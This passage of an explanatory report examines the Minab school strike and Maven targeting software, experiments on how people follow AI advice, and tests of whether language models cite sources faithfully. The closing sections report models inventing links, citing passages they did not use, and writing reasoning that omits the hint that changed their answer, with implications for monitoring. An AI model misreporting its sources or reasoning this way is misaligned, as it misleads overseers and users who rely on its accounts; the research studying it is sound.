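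On 18 September Bloomberg published a different account, based on officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review. According to Torpey, the officials listed overreliance on Maven as one of three failures, along with bad intelligence and outdated satellite imagery. Staff had entered the site in Maven with other candidates, and the site came out as a recommended target for the first day. The software had cut the time spent on target lists from hours to minutes. Some users expected Maven to flag old records or contradictions in the intelligence, though it was unclear why.

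The two explanations are compatible, since assuming that software has made a check it was never built to make is also a human error. But under the September account, part of the blame shifts from the analysts who failed to update a record to the officers who used it through Maven, and the software's designers and trainers also bear some responsibility. The software recommended a site that the DIA had already misdescribed, and nothing in the account suggests that Maven invented the military label.

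The accounts do not establish whether Maven displayed the warnings that appeared in MIDB and MARS. Some Maven users were waiting for Maven to produce them. Maven may have imported the records without the warnings, so those users saw a clean entry while other staff saw an expired one. Or Maven may have displayed the warnings and its users ignored them, as their commanders did. The first would be a loss of provenance inside the software, as with the DIA's notice about the Iraqi fabricator. An investigator could settle this by comparing the database entry with what appeared on a Maven user's screen that week.

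A list of the checks that Maven had and had not made would have corrected the users' false expectation. For this target, it might have shown that the software had not searched for newer or conflicting evidence. Such a line would be very easy to add, but it probably would not have prevented the strike, because the commanders had already set aside more explicit warnings.

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports a broader criticism from Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment. He said that the military uses these systems mainly to produce as many high-value targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. Other former officials told O'Connor that the software had largely worked as programmed and that the people behind it may have been unable to keep up. The first day in Iran fits both views,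 because Maven sped up the production of the target list and nobody sped up verification to match.

### Palantir's reply and the review function

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data's quality. Palantir therefore did not consider it its job to detect contradictions, though some of its users believed the software was doing so.

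A person familiar with the work said that Palantir has since added features to review the underlying intelligence again, look for factors that would disqualify a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. According to Torpey, the features have already caught some anomalies. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reported that by November the company was presenting civilian protection as a selling point.

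There are no public figures for how many errors the features find or miss, or how often they raise false alarms. What they catch depends largely on what they can search. A function that rereads the DIA record would find only that the record is old, which the databases already showed. To catch the Minab error, it would need access to the tool that held the 2019 note, to recent imagery, or to public sources such as the school's website. Even then, if officers are allowed to dismiss its flags as easily as commanders bypassed the older warnings, the function might not change the target list.

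### The legal findings

In September the United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military objective, a failure that "went beyond mere negligence". Torpey reports that, in the mission's view, American forces had known of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and had acted recklessly. The Defense Department declined to comment on the report, and a senior administration official told Bloomberg that the United States "does not target civilians".

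That reply addresses the accusation of deliberately hitting civilians, but a force that never means to hit them can still break the duty to verify its targets. Whether the breach is also a war crime depends on what the people responsible knew and intended. International courts have in some cases accepted recklessness as enough for unlawful attacks on civilians, while the statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge. Lawyers who agree on the facts of Minab can therefore still disagree about criminal guilt.

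Independent lawyers have examined the case since its first weeks. In March, Orenstein (2026) argued in *When Intelligence Fails* that the law of armed conflict requires the military to take the strike seriously so that it can learn, reform and prevent another failure. In November, Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) began a longer assessment, in *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, of whether the available evidence shows a violation of humanitarian law. The legal site Just Security published both pieces while the Pentagon's evidence remained secret.

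The legal result depends heavily on the records. If a commander saw a warning about this site and dismissed it without any check, the case for recklessness is strong. It is weaker if the commander approved a long list after an aide had cleared the warnings in bulk, and weaker still for an officer who saw only Maven's recommendation. A log of who saw which warning, and who dismissed it, would distinguish these cases. It could also clear an officer by showing that they had asked for a new image and been refused.

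### An inquiry that remains unpublished

Within a week of the strike, analysts had finished the first two stages of the standard damage assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible. Three sources told Cohen that by early July the Pentagon had not ordered the third stage, in which analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. They called the omission unprecedented for a strike of this importance. An American official said that the separate investigation announced in March was meant to replace the third stage, and that the case needed people from outside the organisations involved in the strike. One of Cohen's sources disputed this, saying both reviews could have gone ahead at once.

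The investigating officer, a general from outside Central Command, submitted a report in April, which the command kept for further examination. Cohen's sources said the command had restricted the interviews to a handful of officers, although commanders still choosing targets in Iran could have used what the witnesses said. Such secrecy affects targeting as well as public accountability. If the investigators learned in April that people were relying on Maven for a check it did not make, other users needed to know at once.

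On 13 July lawmakers publicly demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). About two dozen Democratic senators asked for an unclassified account, and the Republican senator Mike Rounds also said that Congress had not received enough information. President Trump said he did not think anyone would ever be able to say what had happened. In September officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months. The Pentagon had still not published it at the beginning of December 2026, nine months after the strike. By comparison, the department accepted responsibility and gave details less than a month after an American missile killed 10 civilians in Kabul in August 2021.

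Until the report appears, the public account of Minab depends on a few unnamed people. Harici, The New Arab and many other outlets relay CNN's July report, which cites three sources, and Torpey relays Bloomberg. The 2019 note has better support because an official also described it to the Associated Press. Officials who knew about the bypassed warnings may also have had reason to blame their commanders, and officials close to the commanders to blame the software.

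### How common such errors are

The two strikes can't be used to estimate how often American forces attack misidentified buildings. Investigators looked into Belgrade and Minab because the results were terrible and public. If a missile destroys an empty warehouse wrongly listed as an arms depot, there may never be an inquiry, and the wrong entry may be recorded as a success. The public also seldom hears about it when an analyst spots a school on a target list and removes it.

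The published figures are of little use for estimating how often targets are misidentified. Tenet told Congress that the embassy strike was the only one of the Kosovo campaign that the CIA had organised, so the agency's error rate of 100% comes from a single strike. Minab was one of more than 1,000 targets on the first day, but an error rate of one in 1,000 would assume that all the others were correct, and nobody has published a check of them. CNN's sources said that several targets had records more than 10 years old, but did not say how many of those records were wrong.

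The Pentagon could estimate the rate from a random sample of the targets it struck, including those that caused no complaint. People who had not worked on the targets would compare each file with imagery from the week of the attack. The same sample would show how many files carried an expired-record warning and how many were contradicted by evidence in an unconnected system.

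## Experiments on how people follow AI advice

Officials told Bloomberg that overreliance on Maven contributed to the strike on the school in Minab. A single strike can't show how often people defer to software, and after most strikes nobody checks whether the advice was right. Experimenters can count how often people follow wrong advice because they decide in advance which advice will be wrong.

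Experiments on how people follow AI advice look for two kinds of mistake. People may follow wrong advice, which is the usual measure of automation bias, or reject correct advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion when the adviser is software. Automation bias also includes failing to act because the software raised no alert, as with the users who expected Maven to flag old records. Most experiments, however, test only how people respond to advice they receive.

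### What a reviewer does to a target list

Suppose that software proposes 1,000 targets and 10 percent of them are wrong. A reviewer who catches 30 percent of the errors lets 70 wrong targets through, while one who catches 80 percent lets 20 through. The quality of the approved list also depends on how many of the 900 right proposals the reviewer rejects:

| Errors caught | Right proposals rejected | Wrong targets approved | Right targets approved | Wrong share of approved list |
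|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 70 | 855 | 7.6% |
| 80% | 5% | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |
| 80% | 45% | 20 | 495 | 3.9% |
| 30% | 30% | 70 | 630 | 10% |

The reviewer in the last row rejects 30 percent of the list at random, which catches 30 errors but leaves the approved list no more accurate than the one the software produced. A military unit that publishes only the number of proposals its reviewers rejected therefore reveals little about how well they review. Excessive caution is also a problem, because a commander who receives 495 good targets instead of 855 may press the reviewer to approve more.

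A longer list can cancel out the benefit of a better reviewer. If 10 percent of the targets on each list are wrong, a reviewer who catches 80 percent of the errors lets 20 wrong targets through on a list of 1,000, compared with 7 for a reviewer who catches 30 percent on a list of 100.

### Aircraft identification by civilians and cadets

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) is the broadest test of AI advice in a military task, with 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. Each person completed five practice rounds and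 then ten test rounds.

Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Random advice contradicts a first answer about half the time, and people have little reason to switch when the adviser agrees with them, so participants probably changed their answers in nearly half of the disagreements.

Switching also varied with people's knowledge of, familiarity with and experience of AI, which Horowitz and Kahn combined into an index. The predicted chance of switching on AI advice was 20 percent at the bottom of the index, 25 percent in the middle and 16 percent at the top. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But switching is not always a mistake. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, and someone who can't tell the aircraft apart loses little by taking advice.

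*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Both groups did the same task. The comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could work out the right answer from the picture. With AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of these rounds and civilians in 9.0 percent.

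Those percentages understate the problem because they include rounds in which the advice was right. In rounds with wrong AI advice, the estimated rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians, adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets had better calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the adviser is. In a questionnaire, more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, while more civilians agreed than disagreed.

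Skill at the task probably explains much of the difference in how many errors a reviewer would catch. In practice, cadets identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly and civilians 52 percent. If both groups kept up those scores and received 100 wrong recommendations each, cadets would make the same mistake unaided about 23 times and switch to it about 8 times, letting roughly 31 errors through. Civilians would let through about 66, with 48 mistakes of their own and 18 switches. Most of the errors in both groups would come from people who could not recognise the aircraft, and training them to be suspicious of AI would not improve their recognition.

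The cadets also switched almost twice as often when told that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" as when told that testing was still under way, and it made little difference whether the adviser was human. Civilians of the same age hardly distinguished between the two descriptions. The cadets' response was sensible, but in this experiment the advice was no more accurate when the description was reassuring. A label about testing can increase trust in a wrong answer, so it needs to be accurate for the task the adviser is used for.

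The results on rejecting correct advice are harder to use. Kahn and colleagues report rates of 44.4 percent for cadets and 45.1 percent for civilians, and conclude that training had not made cadets more willing to accept good advice. But the cadets' figure covers 516 rounds, which is about how many easier rounds with AI advice one would expect in total for 236 people, so it appears to include cadets who already had the right answer and had nothing to change. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate distrust of the adviser from confidence in one's own answer.

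Rejecting good advice can also kill people. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

West Point's training in AI and military decision-making may have helped the cadets, but the comparison can't prove it. The civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and those who did earned a few bonus points in their course.

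### Random advice about a simulated drone strike

People deferred much more often in Holbrook, Holman and colleagues' *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). The researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, then showed them eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, with a symbol marking each place as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which kind it was. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, after which participants answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

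| | First experiment, in a laboratory | Second experiment, online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Correct first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct final answers when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Because participants were right more often than not, a robot that contradicted them was usually wrong. In the second experiment, their final answers in these cases were less accurate than chance. They deferred even though the robot had introduced itself as fallible. A humanlike appearance made little difference. People reversed 65.1 percent of their answers when a machine disagreed in a plain text box and 67.9 percent when an animated humanoid disagreed.

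Uncertainty mattered more. In the first experiment, people who kept their answer after the robot disagreed had started out about 66 percent confident on average, compared with 49 percent for those who changed it. Participants could not look at the symbols again, so they had only a faint memory to weigh against the robot's opinion. An officer who doubts that Building 14 is a barracks is in much the same position if the software shows only its answer. If the officer can open the 2019 note, they can check the answer against it.

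Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military procedures for detecting threats. They designed it to make people feel uncertain about a grave decision, and it does not estimate how often trained staff would defer.

### Studies that found little deference

An Australian experiment found no detectable effect of AI advice. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 trainee officers video clips of a stranger approaching friendly troops and asked them to decide whether to shoot. Some clips had correct or incorrect labels like those produced by object-recognition software, and others had none. Neither the presence of labels nor their accuracy made a statistically significant difference to how often trainees made the right decision.

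The trainees could see for themselves whether the stranger held a rifle or a camera, and the researchers had warned them that the labels might be wrong. Either fact could explain why they ignored the software. The sample was also small, and the estimates are imprecise enough that the study could have missed a sizeable effect of the labels.

In a much larger study of strike approval, Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a close replica of a military targeting system and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, which appears in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky writes that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came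 from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. He says the study found no evidence of automation bias, but calls it a single study with clear limitations.

The Israeli participants were more like the people who do this work than Holbrook's students and online volunteers were. However, a preference for human advice over AI advice does not show how many wrong recommendations someone would catch. A person who approves 90 percent of an officer's recommendations and 80 percent of the software's is averse to the software by this measure, but may still approve most of its errors.

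Other research has surveyed officers' opinions of AI. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, gave officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges descriptions of AI systems with varying features. They said they trusted AI more when it had a non-lethal purpose, greater precision, some human control and international oversight. These opinions may not predict how officers use AI, since an officer can sincerely favour human control and still approve a long list of AI recommendations without opening a file.

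### Serving intelligence analysts

Very few published studies observe serving intelligence analysts using AI, and even fewer test whether they catch its errors. *SmartBook* (2023) describes one of the closest examples, a trial of software that drafts situation reports and lets readers move from a question to the claims, their context and the sources. Ten intelligence analysts and two decision-makers from Canadian government boards used it and gave interviews. At first they examined the sources and claims closely. Their trust then grew, as it might with a human colleague, and three of the ten analysts felt no need to do research beyond what the tool presented.

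Checking less is reasonable if the early checks went well and the later reports are as good as the early ones. It becomes risky when the topic or the software changes. A trial of 12 people that relies on their own accounts can suggest that people check less over time, but it can't measure how many errors they then miss.

*The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that analysts may give too much weight to AI assessments because those sound authoritative, and that colleagues may pass on convincing but wrong hypotheses as they share their work. This is an argument about what could happen, and the CIA's own analysts would be the best people to test it on.

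### Whether citations and explanations make people check

The main question for traceability is whether people use the sources shown with an output. A citation could prompt an officer to open the 2012 record, or it could make the answer look so well researched that the officer doesn't open it. The experimental evidence that explanations affect trust is stronger than the evidence that citations lead people to check sources.

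*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) gave participants one of three kinds of support for AI-generated answers: the full source document, passages that a search had selected from it, or supporting text from a language model. People given the model's text trusted the answering AI more and accepted its answers more often. The differences in trust were large, at 0.97 standard deviations compared with the full document and 0.82 compared with the passages. Trust did not differ significantly between the passages and the full document.

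The three groups did not differ in how much they trusted the supporting material, and that trust was unrelated to how often they accepted answers. Apparently, the model's text could improve people's opinion of the AI even if they didn't find it especially credible. Accepting more answers does no harm when the answers are right, but an explanation that increases acceptance of right and wrong answers alike makes people worse reviewers.

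This could happen with Building 14. A model might explain that the official database lists the building as a barracks and that a caller recently mentioned "the boys" returning there. Both statements are accurate, and together they seem to confirm that the building is a barracks, but the explanation leaves out the date of the record and the other meaning of the intercept. An officer who read the source passages would have a chance to notice both, although neither passage mentions the 2019 note.

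Explanations had a more welcome effect in the Israeli experiments, where they reduced aversion to the software and, according to the abstract, promoted "more thoughtful evaluations" of its recommendations. Shereshevsky writes that more detailed information removed the gap between approval of human and AI advice. This is an improvement if participants had been rejecting good recommendations, but the same increase in approval would be dangerous if a recommendation were based on an obsolete record.

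Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti that helps explain the mixed results. The designs that best reduce automation bias encourage people to think critically about an output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort or when they had a more favourable view of AI. A citation that opens the exact passage should therefore help more than a document number that an officer has to look up on another network. It should also be easy to reject a target. If approval takes one click and rejection requires a written justification, officers save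 work by agreeing with the software.

Software can also choose explanations to suit the decision. In *From Text to Trust*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) modelled how analyses written by a language model affect people's decisions, and used the results to choose which analysis to show. This improved appropriate reliance, which means following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. If targeting software used the same technique, an investigator would need to know which analyses it had withheld as well as the one the officer read.

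### Asking people to decide before they see the advice

Withholding the AI's answer until people have given their own can make them think for themselves. Holbrook and colleagues cite research by Buçinca and others in which such measures, called cognitive forcing functions, reduced overtrust in a task about planning healthy meals. They suggest requiring people to deliberate for a period before the advice appears, or giving the advice only on request.

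Answering before seeing the AI's advice gives people only limited protection against bad advice by itself. All participants in the aircraft and drone experiments answered first, and many still abandoned their answer after seeing the advice. Neither experiment included a comparison group that saw the advice first, so they can't show how much worse people would have done that way. Answering first may work better when people have evidence they can go back to, as a targeting officer should have.

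The order of advice may also matter. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American military cadets worked with either a robot or a human assistant for three months. The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which they had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' lives. After the assistant recommended minimising total deaths, 30 of them changed their answer. When it then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again, and about half of the 30 returned to their original answer. Robot and human assistants had similar influence.

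This was a moral choice with no factually correct answer, so the cadets who changed their decisions were not necessarily making a mistake. Every cadet also received the two recommendations in the same order, so they may have followed the latest advice or may have been glad of a reason to protect civilians. Tossell and colleagues recommend that systems present competing values at the same time. For factual questions, the equivalent would be to show an officer the 2012 record and the 2019 note together. If the note appears only after the officer has seen a confidently worded answer, the officer's decision may depend on which one they read last.

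### From volunteers to a targeting cell

Lay participants may be more careless than professionals. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine of the studies it collected and none in four. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, who had no stake in questions such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did work that matched their real jobs, as they did in all four studies that found no bias. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to review the advice properly.

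Other differences, however, suggest that reviewers at work may check advice less carefully than the volunteers did. The experiments involved about a dozen decisions per person, and the West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, whereas someone who approves targets all day gets tired and has a commander waiting. Real advice is also right more often than the random advice in these studies, which makes it harder to stay alert. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who meets one error in ten proposals, and rarely learns which one it was, may check less than a volunteer who sees the adviser fail half the time.

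Field accounts describe more deference to AI than the Israeli experiments found. Serhan (2024), in *Israel's Use of AI in Gaza*, reports that Israeli officers said they sometimes deferred to programs that suggest bombing targets, and officers who used Lavender told +972 Magazine that checks lasted about 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues dispute the usual reading of the Lavender reports. Citing later Washington Post reporting, they argue that the initial accounts of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence in a target commanders were willing to accept.

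The experiments and the field accounts can both be right, because they describe people under different instructions. Participants in an experiment are free to reject every recommendation, whereas an officer whose superiors want a quick approval and do not ask for the underlying intelligence may doubt the software and approve the target anyway. This would look like automation bias in the records, but training the officer to be sceptical would do little to change the behaviour. Kahn and colleagues make a similar point about standing procedures under which staff are told to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. They suggest testing this with teams in a laboratory, where researchers could vary the orders as well as the advice.

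## Tests of whether models cite their sources accurately

A citation can mislead an officer in three ways. The source may not exist, it may not support the statement, or it may support the statement but not be where the model got its answer. A program can check whether the source exists, and a person can read it to judge whether it supports the statement. To find out whether the model used it, researchers have to change what the model reads and see whether the answer changes.

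Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) define faithful citation for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from retrieved documents. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, they call a citation faithful if the model received the cited document, and the document supports the statement and had a causal effect on it.

### Scoring a five-sentence answer

Researchers usually measure support with two fractions:

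Citation recall = statements supported by their citations ÷ statements that need a citation

Citation precision = citations that support their statement ÷ all citations in the answer

Suppose a model receives the 2012 record and the intercept about Building 14, but not the 2019 note, and writes five sentences:

| Sentence | Citation | Does the source support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The database lists Building 14 as a barracks. | 2012 record | Yes |
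| Soldiers have recently returned there. | Intercept | No, "the boys" could be pupils |
| The database entry dates from 2012. | 2012 record | Yes |
| The building is still in military use. | None | No source given |
| Building 14 is therefore a barracks. | None | Summary of the sentences above |

If the summary needs no citation, four sentences need one and two of them have support, so recall is 2/4, or 50 percent. Two of the three citations support their sentence, so precision is 2/3, or about 67 percent.

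These scores depend on the judge's instructions. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a paper on training AI research agents, includes the instructions for its language-model judge. A factual claim that lacks a necessary citation scores zero for recall, but a summary of claims already cited needs no citation. The judge could therefore treat the last sentence about Building 14 as a summary and leave it out of the calculation, although the officer will act on that sentence. A stricter judge would count it and lower recall to 40 percent (2/5). For precision, the same instructions accept a source that supports only some key points of the statement. The intercept mentions people returning to Building 14, so it might pass and raise precision to 100 percent.

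A model can also score well by writing less. If it kept only the first and third sentences, both scores would be 100 percent, but the officer still would not learn about the 2019 note.

### How citations get into an answer

In many systems the model writes citations as it answers, using the labels of retrieved passages. It may cite the wrong passage or one that had no influence on the answer. If it has to write out a web address, it may invent one.

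Other systems let the model answer without citations and then search for documents that match what it wrote. Wallat and colleagues consider these citations unfaithful by design, because the documents played no part in the answer. The search also favours documents that agree with the answer. Given the sentence "Building 14 is a barracks", it will probably find the 2012 record, which would make an answer from memory look as if it were based on that record.

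Software can also bind each citation to a retrieved passage. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Citations API, a developer service that returns references to exact characters in a source document. This should rule out invented sources, because the software already holds the document. But the passage may not support the sentence that cites it, or it may mean something else in context. For example, "Building 14: barracks" looks like a current description if it is quoted without the heading of its table, "Status in 2012".

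### Sources that do not exist

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the web links in answers from ten commercial systems. Depending on the system, between 5 and 18 percent of the links did not work. The researchers looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, and counted it as invented if the archive had no copy. By this measure, 3 to 13 percent of all links were invented. The archive is incomplete, so some of those pages may once have existed.

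Two of the ten systems were research agents, which run many searches and write a long report. On average, they invented 10.7 percent of their links, compared with 4.8 percent for models with ordinary web search. Google's agent invented 13.3 percent and OpenAI's 3.5 percent.

The researchers also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions from 32 academic and professional fields, and 8.2 percent of 168,021 links did not work. When they gave these models a link-checking tool and let them correct their answers, the share of links confirmed as broken fell below 1 percent. A smaller model called the same tool but kept giving links the tool had already flagged.

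An agency with a closed document store can check citations more easily. Its software can compare every cited document number with the list of documents it gave the model and reject any answer that cites something else.

### Support in search engines and research agents

In 2023, Liu and colleagues found that citations fully supported only about half of the sentences in answers from AI search engines (recounted in Abbas, Zia and Windridge, *Cited but Unused*, 2026). Models have improved greatly since, but tests published in 2026 still found many unsupported claims.

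Onweller and colleagues had 14 models search the web and write reports with citations. A program extracted each claim with its link, and a language model judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the claim. The results for six of the models were:

| Model | Links that worked | Pages on the right topic | Claims supported by the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
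| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who checks only that a link opens to a page on the right subject would approve most of these citations. Newer versions were not necessarily better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored more than 20 points below Opus 4.5 on support. All six models now have successors, which need their own tests.

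The support figures may be somewhat too low. When a passage ended with a citation, the program applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, even though it may have belonged only to the last one. The judge also gave no credit in uncertain cases.

Onweller and colleagues found that cited pages supported a smaller share of models' claims when the models were allowed to search more. With a limit of two tool calls (searches and similar actions), the cited pages supported 79 percent of GPT-5.4's claims and 80 percent of Claude Opus 4.6's. With a limit of 150, they supported 17 and 58 percent, although the links still worked and the pages were still relevant. This complicates intelligence work, because a longer search is also more likely to find a document like the 2019 note.

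In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) looked for where such errors enter a report. They examined three open-source research systems in which some models search and summarise, others take notes, and one, called the orchestrator, assembles the report. On 20 questions, citation recall was 58.7 percent for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5 percent for MS-Agent and 7.1 percent for TrajectoryKit, which ran on a much smaller model.

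The researchers compared each component's output with the material it had received and sorted the errors into four types:

- The statement has no basis in that material.
- It relies on material that arrived without a citation.
- It has a cited basis, but the component left the citation out.
- It has some of the citations it needs but not all.

Components that dealt with one document at a time made errors in about 1 to 15 percent of the sampled outputs. An AI-Q component that summarised all the results of a search together had an error rate of 62 percent, and the component that took notes had a rate of 71 percent. Most of the errors in AI-Q's final reports began with the orchestrator. About 70 percent of the orchestrator's errors concerned citations, and the rest were unsupported statements.

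MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited another component's notes instead of a source document. If an answer about Building 14 did this, an officer opening the citation would find a machine-generated summary of the 2012 record. Under Directive 206, analysts should cite the most original usable source, partly to avoid this problem.

Hirsch and colleagues then tried two simple repairs to AI-Q on 50 questions. Giving the orchestrator excerpts from the sources instead of notes raised recall from 64.5 to 69.7 percent and precision from 87.6 to 94.1 percent. Telling it not to use information without a citation raised recall by about as much. The standard errors on recall were three to four points, so the five-point improvement could partly be chance. A language model did the scoring, and its scores matched those of human annotators on 76 percent of the 50 sentences checked.

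### Whether the model used the source it cites

Wallat and colleagues call it post-rationalisation when a model answers from memory and then finds a passage that appears to agree. To test for it, they asked Command R+, a 2024 model trained to answer from documents, a set of questions, copied a few words from each answer into a different passage, and asked again. When the original statement reappeared, the model cited the altered passage in 12 percent of cases if the passage was random, 57 percent if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55 percent if the model had already cited it for something else.

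In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control without the planted words. In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about him. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, though the article was still available.

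Between 9 and 15 percent of citations moved in this way on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and 2.9 percent did on a set based on web pages. The control was most useful for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. All of these passages had a citation before the planting, and 79 to 90 percent still had one somewhere in the answer afterward, so the high rate is not in itself a cause for concern. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three versions of the model that developers had trained with rewards for correct answers, and found no improvement in their citations.

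The planting test measures how easily a citation moves to the wrong passage. The share of citations that are wrong in ordinary use may differ, since the model's original citation of the Heath Ledger article was correct.

Abbas and colleagues tested more directly where an answer came from. They chose a value, such as a year, that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. A model that relied on the passages would give the false value, while one that relied on memory would repeat the original value. For Building 14, a tester could change "barracks" to "warehouse" in the 2012 record and see which word the model used.

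Across six small open models, 1.2 to 15.7 percent of the claims came from memory. The four larger ones still attached a citation to 89 to 100 percent of these claims, even though every passage now gave a different value. Within the Qwen family, the share of claims from memory was 1.2 percent for the smallest model and 13.3 percent for the largest, perhaps because larger models have memorized more. This trend may not hold for the far larger commercial models, which the researchers did not test.

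The rate was also higher when the false value was less plausible. One Qwen model answered from memory 4.6 percent of the time when the researchers moved a date by two to five years, and 16.3 percent when they moved it by 120 to 200 years. Some distrust of a document is reasonable if it puts a modern event in the nineteenth century. In about a quarter of its cases, the largest Qwen model reported both the passage's value and the one it remembered, and objected that the source seemed wrong. An officer would benefit from seeing such a conflict, as long as the model made clear which value came from the document.

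Automatic support checkers were no better than chance at telling which claims came from memory, even though the cited passages contradicted those claims. The checkers were therefore missing plain failures of support. Abbas and colleagues consider the result unavoidable, because a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That is a good explanation for ordinary answers, where the source may in fact agree, but it does not fit their experiment.

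Whether a model used the source it cites becomes important when someone corrects the source, though a reader who has confirmed that the source supports the statement may not care before then. If staff change the database entry for Building 14 from "barracks" to "school", a model that relies on the entry will change its answer, but one that relies on memory may still write "barracks" and cite the corrected entry.

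### Whether written reasoning shows what drove the answer

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text could help an investigator, but it may omit what decided the answer. Researchers test for such omissions by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that the user prefers one of the options. If the hint changes the answer, a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

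*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports such tests on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged its influence 39.7 to 89.9 percent of the time, depending on the model. Earlier work that Young cites found rates of 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. For hints that appealed to the user's opinion, the average across Young's models was 53.9 percent.

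The request "Confirm that Building 14 is a barracks" contains such a hint. A model might discuss the record and the intercept at length without mentioning that the officer suggested the conclusion.

A keyword search found that the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5 percent of their reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of their final answers. An investigator who has only the answers would therefore miss most of these acknowledgements. Young warns that the exact rates depend on the method, since three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Other researchers cited by Young argue that written reasoning can be useful for monitoring even when it is incomplete. An investigator can reasonably treat an acknowledgement as a strong lead, but its absence does not show that the hint had no effect.

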